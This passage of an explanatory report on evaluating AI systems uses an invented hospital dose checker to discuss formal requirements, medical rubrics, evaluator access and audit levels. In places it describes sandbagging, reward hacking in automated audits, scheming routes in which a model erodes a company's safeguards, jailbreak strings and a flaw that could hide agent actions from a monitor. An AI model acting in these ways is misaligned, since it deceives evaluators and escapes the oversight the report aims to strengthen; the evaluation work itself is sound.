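In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used experiments on people to determine how much change to an image a system should tolerate without changing its answer. Their principle was that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's decision either. The task was to say whether a picture contained a car.

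The team began with a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. They compared the checklist with 50 standard ways of altering an image. Forty-five of these were relevant to safety, and 31 of those could vary smoothly from weak to strong. The team chose eight for the experiments, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, so that each represented a different hazard.

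About 2,000 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car" for each one. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues scored each alteration on a scale of visual change, from 0 for no visible loss of quality to 1 for the most severe. They used a statistical test to find the point at which human performance fell.

For frost, people remained as accurate as on the clean pictures up to a visual change of 0.84. Their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. This produced two requirements:

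- Up to 0.84, the system must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
- Up to 0.91, the system must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is barely visible.

An evaluator can check both with black-box access, and the consistency requirement doesn't even need correct labels.

None of the 13 image-recognition models the team tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. For example, ResNet50, a widely used model, was right on 99.57% of the original images and 99.07% of the frosted ones. Testing against the two requirements also revealed different faults. Of seven models tested on compressed images, one ranked second for preserving accuracy and last for consistency.

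The limits apply less widely than the principle. The accuracy limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of lower-resolution pictures, so an evaluator would have to repeat the experiment for a different camera. People also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which made the comparison with machines fairer but probably made the limits more lenient than a driver would want. The accuracy requirement only compares a system's performance before and after a picture is changed, so in one of the paper's examples, a model meets it by recognising one picture in three both before and after a change in brightness.

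The safety body could use this method to show pharmacists the same order with slightly different body weights and find out how large an error they tolerate before they change their decision. The model would then have to tolerate errors of the same size.

### Rules over time

The kidney rule concerns a score that changes from minute to minute. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind. It combines conditions on a changing quantity with terms such as "always" and "eventually, within this period". In it, the kidney rule reads roughly as follows:

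always (new kidney result → eventually, within 0 to 10 minutes, score ≥ 0.70)

The rule applies to orders that pharmacists consider dangerous at the patient's new level of kidney function. Without this condition, the model would have to raise an alarm on every order after every blood test.

The logic also gives a robustness value, which measures by how much the system met or missed the rule. At any moment, the value is the score minus 0.70. The evaluator takes the highest value in the period for "eventually", because reaching the threshold once is enough. The evaluator takes the lowest value across all the kidney results for "always", because one failure breaks the rule.

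Suppose that a kidney result arrives at 14:00. The score for the patient's gentamicin order is 0.41 at first, climbs to 0.62 by 14:08 and slips to 0.60 by 14:10. The highest score is 0.62, so the robustness value is 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08. The minus sign means that the model broke the rule. A positive value would mean that the model met it, and zero that the score only just reached the threshold. (The "reliability distance" that Hu and colleagues report has the opposite sign and is positive when a model falls short.)

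The size of the value is the margin by which the requirement was met or missed. Here, the score peaked 0.08 too low, so the value is −0.08. If the score had peaked at 0.78, the value would have been +0.08, and no error smaller than 0.08 in the scores could have turned the pass into a failure. If two other patients' orders had values of +0.05 and +0.01, the value for the rule as a whole would still be −0.08, the lowest of the three.

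The margin is in units of score, so it doesn't show how late the model was or how much harm could result. A model that reached 0.90 at 14:11 and a model that never went above 0.62 would both get −0.08. The first is slow and the second has failed to recognise the danger, so the developer would need to fix different things. The evaluator should also record when the score first reached 0.70. A margin of −0.08 for gentamicin is also not necessarily less serious than −0.30 for a milder drug.

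A score that reached 0.70 for only one second would satisfy the rule as written. If pharmacists need the alarm to stay on, the rule must require the score to remain at or above 0.70 until someone reviews the order.

### Ranked rules

Two sensible rules can conflict. Say the hospital also wants the pharmacist on duty to get no more than 20 alarms an hour. One evening, clinicians write 26 dangerous orders in an hour. The model can flag all 26 and exceed the cap by 6, or stay within the cap and leave 6 dangerous orders unflagged. Unless the safety body has ranked the rules, it will have to record a finding whatever the model does.

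Ranking the rules settles this in advance. The evaluator compares possible behaviours on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If catching dangerous orders comes first, the model should send all 26 alarms, and the evaluator does not record the 6 extra ones as a finding. If the model sent 30 alarms, 4 of them for harmless orders, the evaluator would record a finding for those 4 because the model could have avoided them without missing a dangerous order.

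The usual alternative to ranking failures is to give each kind penalty points and add them up. If a missed order adds 10 points and an unnecessary alarm adds 1, a model scores better by missing an overdose than by sending 11 unnecessary alarms. A ranking that puts misses first prevents this. But under that ranking, even 500 unnecessary alarms are better than one miss, and by then the pharmacist would be ignoring all of them. The safety body could set a fixed limit of 40 alarms an hour, above which the hospital has to call in another pharmacist.

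Ranked rules also appear in tests of medical chatbots. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test, includes a rule that a chatbot should use Chinese clinical guidelines first, then East Asian ones, and so on outwards, and should explain why when it uses a lower-ranked source.

The dose-checking requirements now look like this:

| Requirement | Precise form | What breaks it |
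|---|---|---|
| Miss limit | In each listed group, missed dangerous orders ÷ all dangerous orders ≤ 0.02 | A rate above the limit in any group |
| False-alarm limit | Flagged harmless orders ÷ all harmless orders ≤ 0.05 | A rate above the limit |
| Dose rule | Same patient, same listed drug: score at the higher dose ≥ score at the lower dose | One pair of orders |
| Unit rule | Same order in different units: same score | One pair of orders |
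| Kidney rule | Highest score within 10 minutes of the kidney result ≥ 0.70 | One late or missing alarm |
| Alarm cap | At most 20 alarms an hour, unless more are needed to flag dangerous orders | One avoidable alarm above the cap |

### Expert-written rubrics for free text

Evaluators mostly use a rubric for systems that write prose, because none of the forms above suits free text. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met.

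The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. For critical behaviour such as sending someone to an emergency department, HealthBench also has 34 shared criteria that several physicians checked.

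Outside evaluators can reuse such criteria on other companies' products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 HealthBench criteria. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

Writing good criteria takes experts a long time. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each of the 2,500 cases in ClinConsensus, and checking each case took another 2 to 4 hours. Models can also write criteria, but the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that automated judges became about 27% more accurate when expert-written criteria replaced model-written ones.

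But an expert's approval doesn't make a criterion correct. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion carries more points than another and no formal link to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) reports a check of HealthBench Professional, a later set for questions from clinicians, against authoritative guidelines. Of its 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881, did not include 67 and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the sorting, with human checks, so the counts may be slightly off. For each contradiction, an evaluator would need to ask whether the physician or the guideline was out of date.

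Zheng and colleagues also based a pass mark on experts' performance. Each of their cases has 30 criteria. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the team set the pass mark at 10. A reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit. Meeting 10 gets 1/21 of full marks, and each further criterion adds another 1/21.

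The median physician's answer met only 9 criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. Practicing doctors evidently leave out some of what a committee of doctors would want included. The paper states that 10 is a reference point for comparing models and does not mark the boundary of safe practice.

### Vague terms and contradictory rules

Raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on a general impression, according to older research cited in *ExecRubrics* (2026). The remedy is to write the expected answer into the criterion. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs its rubric writer to ask whether the answer cites creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, rather than just whether it "mentions the creatinine value". When a conclusion is debatable, the criterion should check the reasoning instead.

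Software can find some of the vague wording that people overlook. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model translate 64 published safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then searched the translated requirements for defects.

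To find ambiguity, the researchers had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to check whether the versions meant the same thing. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the versions differed in meaning. One requirement set an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL a minute, and the next set a limit of 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400, so both limits applied at exactly 200. The rewritten rule starts the upper range just above 200.

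After rewriting, all 12 requirements had a single reading, though not always the original one. One requirement had originally let a pump deliver anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting, at "the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version mentions only the rate. The translations agreed because the new wording was precise, but a dialysis specialist would still have to say whether the volume setting mattered.

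The solver found no contradictions in the 64 requirements, but this shows only that the machine has at least one state in which every rule holds. For example, the invented dose checker could have one rule that any opioid order for a patient with sleep apnoea must score at least 0.70, and another that any order within the standard surgical protocol must score below 0.70. An opioid order within that protocol for a patient with sleep apnoea could not satisfy both. The check would still pass, because the solver could pick a patient to whom neither rule applies. A better query would require the conditions of both rules to hold at once and test whether any score satisfies both rules. If none does, the pharmacists have to rank the two rules or write an exception.

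The solver also labelled two dialysis requirements redundant, meaning that the others already implied them. One of them requires the machine to bypass the filter when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid goes out of range. Another requires the conductivity to stay within range, so logically the bypass is never necessary. In practice, the bypass is there in case something breaks and the conductivity drifts anyway, so deleting the rule would remove a protection. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again.

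Checking that requirements are logically consistent also doesn't show whether they are safe. The researchers planted a fault in each of the 64 requirements in turn, and every altered set remained consistent, even when a rule demanded the opposite of the safe response to cold fluid. They caught 63 of the 64 faults by comparing each altered rule with the original. An evaluator who writes requirements from scratch has no correct original for comparison, so a second expert needs to read them. The method also only approximates rules about time, so the kidney rule would need to be handled separately.

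Rubrics can contain milder versions of the same conflicts. In the list of shared criteria that physicians consulted when writing ClinConsensus, one criterion calls for comprehensive recommendations in an emergency, while another calls for concise emergency prompts without long explanations. A reply can satisfy both by first telling the person to call an ambulance and then explaining. The physicians who wrote the criteria for each case could have explicitly asked for that order.

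### When the experts disagree

Experts may apply even a precisely worded requirement differently. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which a physician marked one reply against one of the shared criteria. Two physicians usually graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing the harshest graders would barely reduce that variation. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

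Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a conversation left out context or was ambiguously phrased. When the conversation was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Doctors apparently find it easier to agree on how well a reply handles an open medical question than to judge advice about a patient whose age or symptoms they have to guess.

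An evaluator can therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to the test cases, but probably not by much, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation. Zheng and colleagues also found in their own data that physicians were more likely to disagree about replies that seemed broadly sensible but left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan unstated. A criterion could require the reply to state the missing threshold or plan.

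Some disagreement will remain, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count it. In the dose-checking case, suppose two pharmacists agree that 900 orders are dangerous and split on another 100. The model misses 9 of the 900 and 30 of the 100. It passes with a miss rate of 1.0% if only the agreed orders count, and fails with 3.9% if all 1,000 do. If the safety body chooses the rule after seeing these numbers, the company will reasonably suspect that the rule was chosen to produce a particular verdict. A cautious rule would treat an order as dangerous if either pharmacist thinks so. The safety body could also publish both rates, so that a hospital can see how much of the failure comes from disputed orders.

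Automated graders have the same problem. GPT-4.1 agrees with the HealthBench physicians about as well as they agree with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for another physician, but its grades can't show which physician was right when physicians disagree.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A system can meet every requirement and still cause harm that none of them covers. A published checklist helps because it draws on other people's accidents as well as the evaluator's own. But evaluators can easily lose hazards while working through one. Hu and colleagues, for example, dropped the entries about time because altering a single image can't represent them. This was reasonable for their experiment, but it leaves out hazards such as a camera that freezes and keeps showing an empty road. An evaluator should list the hazards it drops and record each as a gap in the evidence.

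*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers identify routes to harm independently and compare them with the developer's. The reviewers brainstormed and developed four routes in detail. Some began with a model or over-reliant staff gradually weakening the company's safeguards, allowing a later model to cause harm. A list of what today's model might do wrong would probably omit such routes.

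The same exercise on the invented dose checker might begin when a night nurse asks what happens while the model is being updated. The model stops scoring orders, no alarms appear, and the ward assumes that all the orders are safe. None of the requirements in the table covers this. The safety body could add a requirement that the screen show a warning within a minute whenever scoring stops. Other hazards will become apparent only after a failure, and the evaluator will have to add requirements then.

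### Scores that improve while the hazard remains

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. Their worst-case performance was still a third lower, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. A patient's one reply may be a bad one, so an evaluator should set a minimum for the worst results as well as the average.

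Adding up points can also let a dangerous answer outscore a safe one. Suppose that the invented dose checker also writes a note for the nurse. The safety body awards 10 points for saying that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, 6 for quoting the kidney result and 4 for clear writing, and it deducts 9 for telling the nurse to give the dose anyway. A note that earns all 20 points but tells the nurse to give the dose scores 11, or 55%. A note that says only that the dose is too high and must not be given scores 10, or 50%. To fix this, the safety body can replace the deduction with an automatic failure for any note that tells the nurse to give the dose.

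ClinConsensus weights all its criteria equally and leaves penalties for unsafe advice to future work. It does limit the easy points models can collect, by giving no credit to replies below a pass mark. Across 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as polite communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular patient's care. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of all criteria but scored 32.9% with the pass mark applied.

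Length can also raise a score by swaying an automated grader, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional's length-adjusted score.

No adjustment helps if the measure doesn't track the harm closely enough. Suppose the company lowers the model's alarm threshold and its miss rate falls from 1.8% to 0.9%. The number of alarms doubles, the pharmacists start dismissing them after a glance, and three dangerous doses a year still reach patients, as before. The safety body would have to count the dangerous doses that patients actually received. It would need the hospital's records for that, because sending made-up orders to the model can't show what reached patients.

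## Choosing the access that each requirement needs

Access to the hospital's records is one of several kinds that an evaluator might ask for. Each kind reduces the developer's secrecy or security, so the developer will probably refuse a request for all of them. But if the evaluator asks for too few, some requirements can't be tested. For each requirement, the invented safety body can ask what evidence would show that the system had broken it and what evidence would show that it hadn't.

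### Six kinds of access

With queries alone, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to crash-testing a car, whereas an evaluator with the model's weights can also inspect every component. Queries can show what this particular model does, including in situations that have not come up yet. They cannot explain a failure, and a clean result covers only the inputs tried. The developer reveals very little, because the evaluator sees roughly what a customer would.

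Even here, the evaluator must know which version of the model it is testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. Giving each version an arbitrary identifier would help without revealing anything about the model, though the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to attach the identifiers honestly.

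Scores, logs and reasoning traces show more than the final answer does. The morphine fault shows up only in the scores, because neither order raised an alarm. In language models, the nearest equivalent of a score is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Bucknall and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees these probabilities can measure average performance without asking the same question many times. But an outsider can also use them to work out parts of the model's design.

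Logs support claims about timing and about events that no tester thought to stage, but they omit whatever the developer chose not to record and may contain customers' private details. Reasoning traces are the text that some models write while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these traces let outside assessors identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. A plan to cheat in a trace is good evidence of cheating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them.

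Permission to fine-tune lets the evaluator train the model further on new examples, which can show what the model could do if somebody altered it. A chatbot may repeatedly refuse to give a dangerous recipe and still be able to provide it, and a small amount of harmful training data can undo almost all of its safety training. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out a capability, the model may still have it, because the evaluator may have trained the model badly. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, but it has to host a version of the model with the safeguards removed. For the dose checker, this access would matter only if hospitals could retrain the model on their own patients' data.

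An evaluator with access to the weights and internal activations (the numbers a model computes while handling an input) can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. The evaluator can also study what the model represents internally. Suppose the invented model multiplied each fact about an order by a fixed weight and added up the results. If the weight on the dose was positive, a larger dose could never lower the score, so checking that one weight would prove the dose rule for every patient. In a neural network, the effect of the dose depends on everything else in the order, so checking a single weight can't prove the rule. Weights are also the most attractive target for theft, because anyone with a copy of them has a copy of the product.

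Training data and records support claims about what went into a model and what the developer rewarded. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which began to weight emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes around 2017. This amplified emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An evaluator who had seen the formula could have asked about it earlier. But the same data and training method can produce models that behave quite differently, so they are not enough to establish how the finished model behaves. A dose checker trained on very few dialysis patients might handle them well anyway. Training data can also expose the developer to privacy and copyright claims, and Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the developer's most valuable secret.

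Staff and internal documents can help evaluators establish what a company did, such as whether it followed its own release checklist or shipped a product despite knowing about a failure. They are poor evidence of how the model behaves, because an honest engineer can be wrong about it. Giving this access exposes the developer to the risk of leaks to rivals and the discovery of embarrassing memos. To study unreleased models, METR would ideally have more than documents and interviews. Mother Jones reported that it wants roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

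### Whether queries are enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) dispute a claim Google made in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated and argues nearly the opposite.

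Evaluators who can only query a model can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses tend to miss strange failures, such as strings of apparent gibberish that bypass a chatbot's safeguards. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that the developer could later remove. When they do find a fault, the outputs offer few clues to its cause, so the developer may train away the reported examples and leave the underlying problem in place.

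Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo, which has an interest in deeper access, but most of these points are hard to dispute. The paper's evidence includes several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which researchers designed using an open model's weights and then sent to the closed models. This shows how useful weights are, but also that an evaluator who can only query a closed model can sometimes benefit from using an open model's weights.

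Cen and Alur defend queries as the necessary minimum, though they agree that queries are often not enough. They write each requirement as a quantity *g* that must not rise above zero. Two of the dose-checking requirements then look like this:

- Miss limit: *g* = miss rate − 0.02, for each group of patients
- Dose rule: *g* = the largest value of (score at the lower dose − score at the higher dose), over every possible pair of orders

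Both quantities depend only on inputs and outputs, so the weights can't change what counts as a breach. The miss rate is an average, so a sample of orders can estimate it. The dose rule, however, concerns a maximum over every patient and every listed drug. The morphine pair puts *g* at 0.07 or more, which breaks the rule. But a million pairs without a fall would not prove that *g* is zero because, as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

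Queries are therefore enough to estimate an average or to show that a system has broken a rule, but they can't show that it never will. Evaluators also need many more queries when failures are rare.

Cen and Alur overstate the case for queries when they say that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, because an AI system, unlike a hiring manager under audit, can't misreport its preferences. A model that sandbags does something very similar. Volkswagen's cars did too. Their software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an emissions test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time.

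The access an evaluator needs also depends on who has to prove compliance. If the evaluator presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the developer gains by withholding evidence. If the evaluator presumes that the system doesn't comply, the developer has to supply the evidence and has a reason to give the evaluator access. The safety body could presume compliance with the miss limit, which it can test for itself, and ask the company to prove any claim that the system never does something if the company wants the hospital to rely on that claim.

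### Why outputs cannot confirm a privacy guarantee

Suppose the hypothetical company promises that nobody can tell from the model's scores whether a patient's record was in the training data. The safety body can sometimes disprove this with queries. If the model gives an oddly confident score for one very unusual patient and an uncertain score for a nearly identical one, it has probably memorised the first patient's record. But finding no such case doesn't prove the promise, because the safety body may have tried the wrong patients.

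There is a deeper difficulty, because the strongest form of this promise compares two training runs. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical version, requires the following for each person's record and for any result that training might produce:

probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

The number ε sets how strict the guarantee is. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing a patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The evaluator has only one finished model, trained either with the record or without it, and cannot tell from its outputs how likely the other training run was to produce the same result.

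The evidence for the promise is in the training procedure, which usually adds a measured amount of random noise so that no single record has much influence. The safety body would need to read the training code, check the calculation of ε, and see records showing that the company used this code to train the model it sells, but it would not need the patients' records.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

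In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with probabilities and reasoning traces; safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
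| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
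| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

Audits at the lower two levels can reveal mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no sign in three weeks of queries that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

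Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several of the authors work at organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so a developer might want a second opinion on how much auditing it needs.

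The November agreements at OpenAI don't fit neatly into one level. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists access to source code, training data and staff discussions, which resembles AAL-2, but Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1. A level also describes an audit as a whole, so it is a poor guide to the access that any one requirement needs. The safety body could find the morphine fault in an afternoon with far less than AAL-1 access, and an AAL-2 audit could miss a false privacy claim if it sampled the wrong training files.

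### The seven stages of 2021

An older scale, by Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, describes how much of the model an auditor can see and change:

1. Process access: checklists about how the developer built the model, with no access to the model itself.
2. Model access: queries with made-up inputs.
3. Input access: queries with the real inputs used in training and checking.
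4. Output access: the true results for those inputs as well.
5. Parameter control: permission to change the model's settings and retrain it, without knowing what type of model it is.
6. Learning objective: knowledge of what training rewarded.
7. White-box access: everything, including the model's architecture.

Akula and Garibay suggest checklists for low-risk systems and more openness as the risk grows. Their middle stages suit a specialised model such as the dose checker better than the AALs do. At stage 4, for example, the safety body could compare the model's scores with pharmacists' decisions on real orders. Stage 5 is much harder to set up for a large language model than Akula and Garibay suggest. They call it simple, but OpenAI says that large fine-tuning experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have.

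Process information is at the bottom of the 2021 scale because it substitutes for access to the model. In the AALs, auditors get more internal documents and interviews at each level, as well as deeper access to the model. Akula and Garibay thought white-box access was better suited to internal auditors and in-house consultants, while Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have it from AAL-3 upwards. The biggest difference is that none of the seven stages provides a way to discover that the company has deceived the auditor by showing them the wrong model. The ability to detect this is a large part of what separates the top two AALs from the rest.

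### Widening access without handing over the model

A developer can bring evaluators on site to examine its model. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. OpenAI tried it between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Customers can't query that system, so outsiders would have struggled to find this weakness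 remotely. On-site evaluators still have to trust that the files are complete and that the code they are shown is the code in use. They must also assume that the company can see whatever they do on its devices.

Evaluators can avoid travelling by using a secure remote environment. The evaluator sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run them on the real model and return the results but not the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the evaluator can run any analysis it likes. The developer can't safely return every result, because some combinations of internal numbers would let the evaluator rebuild the model, so someone has to rule on disputed requests. In one version, the evaluator writes its analysis on a mock model and the developer approves the code before running it on the real one. The evaluator has to trust that the server ran the right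 model and returned the true results.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, could reduce the need for that trust. In principle, neither side can see what the other puts into it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the software inside.

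When a test is too expensive for outsiders, the developer can run it while they watch. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Over several weeks, outside assessors reviewed the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. The assessors had to trust that OpenAI had really tried to make the model dangerous and had shown them all the results. An evaluator can rely less on trust by choosing some of the test cases at the last minute or by repeating a sample of the tests.

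Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The invented company could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and then prove that the model with that fingerprint gave certain scores to certain orders. The safety body would not have to take the company's word for the calculation, but it would still have to trust that the hospital runs that same model and that the safety body's own test orders were good.

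### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret

Most of these arrangements protect the developer's secrets and expose the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide. If P is what a party wants to keep private and R is what it requires from the other, the problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

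P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer)

The evaluator wants to see weights and training data. The developer wants to be sure the evaluator isn't stealing anything or exceeding the agreement, and the easiest way to check is to watch the tests.

When an evaluator queries a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question. If the safety body sent its 1,000 withheld dangerous orders this way, it could no longer safely reuse them. The developer wouldn't see the pharmacists' verdicts, but its own pharmacists could supply them. If two pharmacists each spent five minutes on every order, replacing the set would take about 167 hours of their combined time.

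Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends, and OpenAI says it has given this to outside assessors where needed. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. The safety body has an easier solution because the dose checker is a small specialised model. The company could install a sealed copy on a hospital computer with no outside connection.

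An evaluator that keeps its tests secret from the developer can lose some of the developer's help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give the evaluator more information about the model without seeing the tests, and that independence may be worth keeping even if the evaluator has to rediscover what the developer already knew. Another option is a neutral third party that could see both sides' information, if they could agree on one.

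### When more material did not help

Wider access usually gives evaluators more to read, and they increasingly use AI for some of that reading. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether extra material improves an automated auditor. The study used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation to provoke bad behaviour, a second model responds, and other models score the result from 1 to 10. It covered four pairings of auditor and target, with 20 audits for nearly every combination of pairing, behaviour and material.

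In one experiment, researchers gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on when inventing scenarios. They measured reward hacking, meaning that the target used an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. With the codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored below 2 without it, so their scores had little room to fall.

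In another experiment, the auditor received records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test. Reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied only the summary of the paper describing that test, so the auditor had apparently learned more from a paragraph about how to provoke cheating than from the target's own history. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms. Neither the records nor the summary consistently affected the other two behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wanted a bad change to the code.

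A lower score may not mean a worse audit. The codebase may have limited the auditor to a scenario that offered few temptations, or it may have made the scenario more realistic, so that the target behaved as it would in ordinary work. Realism ratings rose in the two pairings where reward hacking fell, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

The codebase was an unrelated open-source project, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a developer's own code would help an evaluator. The results are still a good reason to run a small trial before giving an automated auditor a large number of documents, and to try more than one auditor model.

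### The least access for the dose checker

The safety body can judge the miss limit from alarms alone if it has its own set of dangerous orders. It needs scores to find breaches of the dose rule. To show that the rule always holds, it would have to analyse the weights, unless the company makes the proof easier. For example, the company could add a few lines of code that replace each score with the highest score the model gives at that dose or any lower one. The 20 mg morphine order would then score 0.62 instead of 0.55, and the final score could never fall as the dose rose. An engineer could confirm this by reading those lines, without seeing the weights.

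Querying the model isn't enough to test the kidney rule, because the rule also depends on how quickly the hospital's laboratory system sends results. A query might show that the model gives a gentamicin order a score of 0.81 once it has the new kidney result. But if the laboratory system sends results only every 15 minutes, the alarm can still come too late.

| Requirement | Least access that suffices | What the safety body still has to trust or check |
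|---|---|---|
| Miss limit | Queries that return alarms, using withheld orders from every patient group | That the hospital runs the version it tested |
| Dose rule: finding a breach | Queries that return scores | Nothing further about the model's internals, since one pair of orders is enough |
| Dose rule: showing that it always holds | The code that stops the score from falling or, without such code, the weights and a method that can analyse them | That this code runs on every order |
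| Kidney rule | Time-stamped logs of kidney results and scores from the hospital's own installation, plus the pharmacists' list of dangerous orders | That the clocks agree and the logs are complete |

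## Testing behaviour and deciding whether a requirement is met

Now that access is settled, the invented safety body can choose cases for its first round of tests in two ways. Sampling draws cases at random from the conditions the requirement covers, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in use. Directed search picks cases that look likely to fail. The body needs sampling to test the miss limit, but directed search suits the dose rule because a single bad pair violates the rule.

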